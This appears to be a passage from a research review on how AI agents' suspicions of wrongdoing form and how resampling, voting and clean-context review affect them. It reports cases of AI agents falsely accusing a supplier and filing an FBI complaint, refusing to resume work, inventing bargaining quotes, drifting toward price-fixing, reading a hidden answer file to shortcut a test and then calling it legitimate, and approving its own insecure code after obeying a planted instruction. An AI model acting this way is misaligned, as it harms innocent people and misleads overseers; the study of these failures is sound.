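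Verdicts change mostly in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied on ten of its 50 comparisons, and on those ten, two answers to the same comparison disagreed about a third of the time. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a legal expert read opposite answers to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument, so someone who saw just one would have had no reason to doubt it.

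Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave much steadier answers than GPT-4o but was no more accurate. It agreed with the court's decision 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. These numbers imply that Claude chose the losing side in all 20 answers on at least 37% of the questions, so no amount of voting would have moved it toward the court's decision on those questions. That decision is a debatable standard, since one of the court's own judges disagreed with it.

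Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a story flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the unedited story. Telling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to flip. This is a concern for a director whose payments have an innocent explanation, although the study used quarrels from Reddit, which differ greatly from financial accounts.

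Agents that have to act show the same sensitivity. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, in 25 versions each, and ran every version 100 times. In one dilemma, a customer of a financial firm asks what the firm does with personal data, and the agent has instructions to send a link to the privacy policy instead of answering. Six of the nine models answered the customer directly in roughly half of the runs. But these rates combine five wordings of the same situation, and across the study, rewording alone could shift a model's rate by as much as 99 percentage points. A rate near one half may therefore mean that the model's choice varies between runs of the same wording, or that it is consistent for each wording but differs between wordings. Resampling a single wording can reveal only the first kind of variation.

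*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats stability across repeated samples and stability across rewordings as separate, and finds that a model can gain one while losing the other. An agent could give the same verdict on the three payments in all nine samples and still reverse it if the question called them "transfers to a related party".

Temperature affects some models far more than others. Libert and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never did at any setting. Resampling usually uses a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, which changes the behaviour under test for a model like DeepSeek V3.1. A majority vote at 0.6 would favour the illegal trade slightly more often than a single run.

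### Why voting works better on sums than on verdicts

Voting among a model's own answers became popular through mathematics. In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

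Voting can pick the right answer even when most answers are wrong. If a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right number will still be the most common. A verdict on wrongdoing has only three options, "yes", "no" and "not enough to tell", so wrong answers are concentrated on one or two of them, and a right answer given 30% of the time will rarely be the most common.

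Voting has the same weakness on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites figures from *When Self-Consistency Backfires* showing that voting lowered two small models' chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of hard science questions with four options. Confidence was just as high in dissenting answers as in majority answers, so it did not help identify the right ones.

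Voting across samples does little when the answers hardly vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude made the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the people. For the group that the models predicted worst, combining five runs was statistically no better than using one, because the errors ran in the same direction each time.

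### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repetition could remove in principle. They divided error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. A yes-or-no verdict makes this easy to calculate. Count "wrongdoing" as 1 and "no wrongdoing" as 0, and take an innocent case on which each answer has a chance $p$ of being a false alarm. The expected squared error of one answer is $p$, which splits into

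$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 20%, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so variance makes up four fifths of the error. If $p$ is 90%, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so variance makes up a tenth. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. They used the squared-error version for coding tasks and mainly used a related logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions.

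The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, fixing real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4's answers to one question about disconnection switched between the two options on almost every sample, but the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable.

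Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took the models longer to think about. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors varied much more. In the software repairs, runs with more actions showed the same pattern. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

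If this carries over to suspicion, a verdict reached after a long investigation depends more on chance than a quick one, and resampling would improve it more. But resampling would probably remove less variance than the study's figures suggest. In the exam tasks, the researchers also changed the worked examples before each question, so part of the variance comes from differences in context. Resampling from one saved session keeps the context fixed, so it wouldn't remove that part.

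To test repetition directly, Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of hard science problems. The model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, while the bias stayed where it was. For the yes-or-no verdict, the error after averaging is

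$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{E}$$

With 32 answers, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.045 when $p$ is 20%, but only from 0.90 to 0.813 when $p$ is 90%. Unlike a majority vote, the average also preserves the fact that a fifth of the answers reported something suspicious when $p$ is 20%.

The paper warns that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because "state can typically not be reset". An agent can draw 32 verdicts on the director before it does anything, but once it has emailed the police, it can't undo that and sample the action again. Random differences also build up over a task, because every later vote starts from whatever the agent has already done.

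Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with definite right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Suspicion of wrongdoing could be such a case, because the right verdict on an ambiguous payment is much harder to specify than the right answer to a science exam question.

### Errors that return in every sample

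In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer.

They then tested methods for spotting mistakes. One of these, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

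$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If the AI finds wrongdoing in 10 of 15 answers and says in the other 5 that the records are not enough to tell, $H$ is 0.64. If all 15 agree, $H$ is 0. In this method, a high $H$ is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

The researchers scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On school science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46 when they were self-consistent.

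The low score follows largely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement had almost nothing to find. The detectors they trained on the model's internal activity are more informative, because they don't depend on disagreement between samples. Their scores dropped from 0.92 to 0.79, so self-consistent errors looked more like correct answers inside the model as well. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

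These were small or older models answering factual questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar problem in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They mostly varied the questions instead of repeating them, for instance by rewording them, translating them or reordering the options. Even so, 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

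Judging by the study's figures, keeping only highly consistent answers would still have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Agreement among samples therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in a verdict, but most of the errors would pass a consistency check.

Althoubi cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was simply asked the same hard science questions repeatedly. It was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because students collected the answers without recording the exact model versions.

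Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding of more scatter in longer answers, because they compared long and short reasoning by models that were already using it, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning also cut the share of questions that the models usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7, so voting helped about as much as before relative to the errors that remained. An agent that reasons before it accuses anyone therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its samples are more likely to agree when it does make one.

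A second model can sometimes catch an error that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal activity to their detector for Llama 3.1 8B, its score on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. But newer models may have more mistakes in common. Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that letting another model overrule the vote can help a weak model, but it could not establish that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

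A user can test in advance whether to vote at all. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* used trial calls to choose between a single answer and a vote, and the chosen method did better than the alternative on 120 new items. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small set of cases with known answers before trusting agreement in a new field. For payments to directors, those cases would be old ledgers that auditors have already settled, including some with leases in the wrong folder.

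## How suspicion can grow within one session

Samples from one saved context don't show how the agent's suspicion built up before that point. In a simulation from early 2025, an agent went from misreading a delivery date to reporting a computer crime.

### The vending machine and the FBI

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email and told a second AI, the sub-agent, to put them in the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

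Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The trouble began when the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing to stock. The agent also wrongly believed that the rules would end the business after ten days without sales.

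The agent concluded that the system had failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an "Executive Team" about imminent collapse, and announced that it was closing the business. The business stayed open in the simulation, which went on charging $2 a day. Because the agent thought the business no longer existed, it first complained of unauthorised fees, then addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center describing an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to carry on, it refused because "only crimes are occurring". It later listed $24 as stolen, which is twelve days of the ordinary fee.

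Most of these steps make sense given the one before. If the business really had closed, anyone still taking money from its account would be worth reporting. But the fee looked unauthorised only because of the agent's own closure notice. Someone who read just the last few emails might have agreed that something was wrong. But the daily fee was in the original instructions, and a reviewer with those and the bank entries could have explained every charge.

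Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods. It treated even the supplier's response as evidence of guilt, calling it "deliberately evasive".

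### What a rerun would have changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. In the second-shortest, it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new one. Only one of the five runs ended with a report to the FBI, so a rerun probably would not have, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 62%.

Resampling only the last message would almost certainly have produced the accusation again, because the closure notice and the complaints about fees were already in the context. Nobody tried this, but the rest of the run comes close to testing it. The software kept prompting the agent to continue for nearly 700 more messages, and the agent never went back to work.

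The misreading that started the trouble was much less a matter of chance. Backlund and Petersson found that models usually failed in the same way, by treating the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. After this mistake, OpenAI's o3-mini spent its worst run trying to reach someone who could fix the problem, and later forgot how to use its tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was nearly bankrupt when it still had about half its money. So a rerun might have avoided the accusation but repeated the misreading. Checking the stock again later that day would have corrected the misreading.

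An agent can also recover without a restart. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an email it had already seen, realised that the goods had arrived, and made some sales.

Andon Labs has since found a way to repeat decisions from real deployments. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, describes copying a deployed agent's history at a chosen moment and continuing from there in simulation. In one case, a radio station run by Gemini had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The team replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

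The same technique could trace an accusation to its source. Running copies of the AI from the morning of the delivery, the first failed restocking and the closure notice would show when the accusation became likely.

### Later models and real shops

The models in the original study are out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and the best models earn a small fraction of that. An agent in this version has good reason to suspect some suppliers and would make mistakes if it trusted them all.

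Recent reports focus more on what the agents themselves do wrong. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. The report doesn't count false accusations, so it doesn't show that newer models have stopped making them. *MerchantBench*, a test with 48 year-long runs of a simulated online business, still lists reinforcing incorrect assumptions through memory as one way agents fail. Its best setup reached 27.3% of human participants' final net assets.

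Agents in real businesses also escalate their language. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in company offices. At one of them, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand. The agent acting as chief executive, a Claude 4 Sonnet model, noted that the staff had not responded for more than 30 minutes and wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse". The company thinks such language escalates as models respond to their own output and to each other's. It did not see the agents seek power in ways that matched the language, so dramatic wording is weak evidence that an agent is about to act. Reminders from staff or sensible customers about the goal of making a profit helped bring the agents back to their work.

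An agent can also lose evidence as a session grows. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that a Gemini agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context, leaving it without a record of what it had bought. An agent that has lost the record of approving a payment might similarly find that payment suspicious later.

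*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI agent in San Francisco that dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder, but the attendance figures supported the finding of lateness regardless of what the agent remembered.

GPT-5.5, which took over the café, made a mistake more like the one about the daily fee. When the team asked it to justify the opening hours, it answered that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them. The café had never been open at other times, so, as Petersson points out, the schedule determined what sales the agent could see.

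### Measuring whether reasoning hardens a belief

These cases show that an agent can talk itself into a belief, but not how often models do. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this tendency statistically, using a rule about changes of mind called the martingale property.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the director is stealing and is about to open another folder. If it expected the folder to raise that figure on average, it should have raised the figure already. It could reasonably expect a 60% chance that the folder will take the figure up to 90% and a 40% chance that it will take it down to 15%, because these average out to 60%. In general, if $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step of reasoning and $\Delta b$ is the change that follows, a rational reasoner satisfies

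$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

for every starting belief $p$. The belief may move a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting point alone.

To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line through many pairs of beliefs and changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, $\beta_1$, which should be about zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means beliefs that start higher tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start lower. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

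They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, value-laden claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Each model reasoned step by step in writing under three different system prompts. Of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question, 51 had a positive score. The three exceptions were all on paper reviews, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief.

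The average score per step of reasoning was 0.103 on value-laden questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.037 on forecasts, so the effect can build up over several steps. If a model's beliefs on two claims started 20 percentage points apart and each step widened the gap at the average rate, the gap after five steps would be 33 points on value-laden questions and 24 points on forecasts. A suspicion of wrongdoing probably falls in between, because it can involve both questions of fact, such as whether a lease exists, and questions that are partly a matter of judgment, such as how bad an undocumented payment looks.

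Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average score across the whole study, including a version in which two copies of a model debated each other, was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no system prompt. Debate did reduce entrenchment. Among the forecasting setups, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, but the study did not establish such a link for paper reviews.

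The beliefs in this study are estimates by another model, GPT-4o, which read each piece of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. If GPT-4o tends to see arguments as building toward a conclusion, the scores could be inflated. Its ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators, at 0.88 and 0.72, but each evaluator covered only about 20 problems. The models tested are also old, and DeepSeek R1, the one most like later reasoning models, was much less prone to entrenchment than the others.

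A positive score also doesn't prove that a model's first words caused its later ones. A model with a trained bias against directors might open with mild suspicion and end with strong suspicion because it had more room to express the bias. The first belief would then predict the change without causing it. Because the regression pools different questions, it can't distinguish this case from one where a model happened to start with a suspicious remark and built on it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run the same question many times and check whether the runs that happened to open with more suspicion also ended with more. Macar and colleagues' experiment with pasted reasoning is better evidence that earlier text can itself change a verdict.

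### Chance drift and systematic drift

Drift can start by chance, when an early sentence happens to express suspicion and the agent builds on it. Most other starts would have gone differently, so restarting corrects this chance drift. It does not correct systematic drift, in which nearly every start leads to the same suspicion.

Suppose that an agent which forms a suspicious first impression of an innocent case goes on to a verdict of wrongdoing 90% of the time, while an agent without that impression does so 5% of the time. If the impression arises in 20% of starts, one complete restart has a false-alarm rate of

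$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

or 22%. A majority vote of eleven complete restarts would be wrong about 2% of the time. If someone instead drew all eleven answers from a session in which the impression had already formed, the vote would almost always be wrong, as with the difficult ledgers.

If a suspicious first impression arises in 95% of starts, a single restart is wrong 86% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven restarts is wrong 99.8% of the time. With these numbers, voting helps only if suspicious first impressions arise in fewer than about 53% of restarts. Above that, the likely cause is a trained bias or misleading records, which every start shares.

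Research has found considerable chance drift in long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) compared tasks given all at once with tasks revealed a piece at a time, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The 15 models did 35% worse on average when the information came in pieces. They often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early, and then relied on it too heavily when more details arrived. An agent that reads one folder after another is in a similar position.

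Laban separated aptitude (performance in the best conversations) from unreliability (the gap between the best and the worst). *SeDT* (2026) reports that aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended much more on how the conversation went. Starting again gives such a model another chance, but a vote across several conversations helps only if most of them go well.

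Other errors are systematic and recur in most runs. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Over 210 runs with several prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. A prompt that said the car was parked in the user's driveway didn't solve the problem. Restarting and voting would be useless here, because almost every run leads to the same wrong idea. This is one question and one small model, but recommending walking because the trip is short resembles suspecting a shell company because its address is a director's home.

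Removing the model's own remarks can help when those remarks carry an error forward. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of data analysis, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, a problem the paper calls context pollution. When its earlier answer was removed, the model wrote correct code.

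In tests of four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations, replacing all the model's earlier answers with a placeholder lowered response quality only modestly. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, lowered it much more. Replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full, although a summary of a suspicion would still pass it on.

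### When longer reasoning corrects a mistake

Longer reasoning can entrench a model's mistakes, but it can also correct them. The strongest evidence that it helps is Althoubi's comparison of the same weights with and without reasoning, in which reasoning greatly reduced the share of questions that the models usually got wrong. In the car-wash experiment, nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with extended reasoning, although the model still answered wrongly in at least 85% of such runs. In the study by He and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's changes of belief were more likely than the other models' to move toward the truth.

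Further reasoning seems to help mostly before the model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how strongly several families of reasoning models favoured each answer after each step. The models typically made a series of temporary guesses, then switched abruptly to one stable answer, often in a single step. Reasoning after that point left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no effect on accuracy. So a model can abandon an early idea, but asking it to keep thinking after it has settled is unlikely to change the result.

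The point at which a model settles on an answer varies from case to case. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reasons about pictures. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was the favourite by the midpoint of the reasoning and remained so until the end. In the rest, the wrong option took a lasting lead only in the second half. Resampling an agent's suspicion from the midpoint would therefore sometimes be too late to change the verdict. Resampling from before the agent opened the first suspicious record is safer but takes more computation.

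## Experiments with review in a clean context

Resampling from an earlier point in a session requires choosing that point, which is unnecessary when a new instance reads only the case file. The closest experiments to this kind of review test how well models find errors in code, documents and reasoning, not how well they assess accusations against people.

Checking code and checking a suspicion of wrongdoing are similar to some extent. A model that overlooks a bug in code it has just written might also overlook a gap in its own argument that a director is stealing. But a false finding about code wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, while a false finding about the director could start a police investigation. A method that catches more errors by reporting more suspected errors could therefore be useful for code but harm the director.

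### A new session compared with self-review

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. The model then planted five errors in each piece. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited one of Anthropic's protocols to OpenAI. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

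| What the reviewer had in its context | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session: the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines the two:

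$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of planted errors found, $FP$ the number of false findings and $FN$ the number of planted errors missed. If a reviewer finds two of the five errors and reports three things that aren't errors, it scores 4/(4 + 3 + 3), or 40%. The formula penalises a false finding as much as a missed error, and few people would accept that weighting when deciding whether to accuse someone of theft.

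The new session's lead is robust only in the comparison with a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). If those two conditions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about four of every thousand such experiments. The lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the lead over a new session that also saw the original request is borderline (p = 0.057).

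Song originally claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew the broader claim in the second version of the paper. The first version had tested only the first of the three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also found that 92% of the findings in one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. Dropping that run raised the average for self-review from 24.5% to 27.1%. If Song had kept the run, all three comparisons would have been significant.

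Language may have affected even the robust result, because reviewers in new sessions tended to write in English, while reviewers in the original session wrote in Korean. English might have helped the model reason, but it might also have lowered its score, because the scoring software compared keywords in each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors. So the study supports holding a second review in a new session, but it doesn't establish that a new session works better than one careful review in the original session.

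More rounds of review may do harm. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that an earlier experiment with repeated rounds produced 62% more false findings and worse reviews overall. Song does not rely on that experiment's conclusions in the newer paper, but the second self-review in the table also had lower precision than the first. A reviewer that has already listed every problem it noticed may invent some when asked for more. Repeatedly asking an agent whether anything else about the director looks suspicious could have the same effect.

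### False findings in sound work

On average, the new-session reviewers found 1.4 of the five errors planted in each piece of work and reported 3.1 false findings. Some of the false findings may have been real defects, because the software counted any problem that nobody had planted as false. Since every piece contained errors, the experiment can't show how often a new-session reviewer condemns work that has nothing wrong with it, which is the rate that matters most for an innocent director.

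*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a test in which a coding agent, allowed to run code, judged 143 correct programs and 157 faulty ones. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of the correct ones (18.2%). At that rate, the 9,980 innocent ledgers in the earlier example would produce about 1,800 false alarms.

Judging from the logs, this can happen when the agent assumes from the start that something is wrong, even though it has no history with the program. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews and rejected the program every time. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and then ran only that version, so it never tested whether the original worked.

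In each of two pairs of related models, the stronger model rejected fewer correct programs than the weaker one (3.8% against 18.6% in the first pair, and 9.4% against 18.4% in the second).

### Whether a new session finds different errors

If drift caused most of a reviewer's mistakes, a review in a new session should find errors that a review in the original session missed. To check this, Song compared pairs of reviews and calculated what share of the errors found by either review were found by both. The share was 52.2% on average for two reviews in separate new sessions, and 59.9% for one review in a new session and one in the original session, so changing the context did not clearly change which errors the model noticed.

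Adding a second model made more difference. In the first run, the new-session reviews found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Another set of new-session reviews by the same model raised the total to 64, while a set by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. The larger gain may be because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, since two sets of its reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

The three sets of new-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. These counts vary more than one would expect if the reviewer had the same chance of finding each error in every run, so something other than sampling noise may have changed between runs. A single clean-context review may therefore be a less stable check than it sounds.

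### Errors in the model's own text

Where a mistake appears in a conversation can affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. In a simple example, the error is that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected this when the user had apparently written it, but let it stand when it appeared in its own reply. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

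$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

Tsui planted those errors, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems for a clean context, where an agent's earlier reasoning can appear as someone else's text or not at all. When models saw their own real, uncorrected mistakes presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known how to fix the rest. Planted errors are often easier, because a model may know how to correct one even when it fails to notice it in its own reply.

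Tsui traced the blind spot largely to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Answers in collections written by reasoning models typically contained dozens or more. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the user's text from the model's own. Shifting this activity toward the "user" side made the models correct more of their own errors.

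Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so an agent might get part of the benefit of a clean context without leaving its session. He and colleagues had much less success asking models to consider that they might be wrong, perhaps because their questions were about contested beliefs instead of arithmetic mistakes.

### Judging an action after taking it

Newer models can still be lenient about their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the action appeared in a user's message in a new context. At other times it appeared in the model's own previous turn or in the same reply as the rating.

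In a new context, the models' ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when a model rated code from its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The models mainly erred by rating broken code too highly. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

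Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it judged the leak as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length produced no consistent improvement.

Aditya and Gerson, researchers in the MATS programme, saw a similar split when a model judged a possible case of cheating. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking for hints, many of them false. The program that gave the hints also revealed the location of the file containing the number, and the model read that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether its own shortcut was legitimate, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never did when they attributed the shortcut to another party.

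These results bear most directly on an agent that has already acted. If it freezes the supplier's account and someone then asks whether the freeze was justified, a new instance would probably give a less biased answer than the agent would. The effect of a clean context on a suspicion about somebody else is harder to predict. The agent might defend its accusation as it would defend its code, but neither experiment tested that. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test sessions with many turns, where drift has the most time to build up.

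Khullar and colleagues may have found a larger benefit than Song did because the tasks differ. Song's reviewers had to search a whole document for errors that nobody had pointed out, and a clean context doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate a single action. An agent that has already singled out three payments needs to judge them more than it needs to search, so its task is closer to the one Khullar and colleagues set.

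### Whether a model favours its own writing

A new instance might find the first one's report convincing because it reads like something the new instance would have written. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a tendency to rate one's own output too highly.

Self-preference bias is difficult to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right every time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) therefore compares answers of equal quality, and accounts for models that underrate their own answers as well as those that overrate them. Having the judge score several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

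Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models choose from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose 20 ingredients, 30 times over. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. On average, GPT-5.5 gave its own selections 5.78 and other models' 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35.

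Much of this came from real differences in quality, since some models' selections scored well with nearly every judge. The researchers found no sign of self-preference after they adjusted for that and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

The judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, and the true source made no difference. Compared with their blind scores, six judges both raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second.

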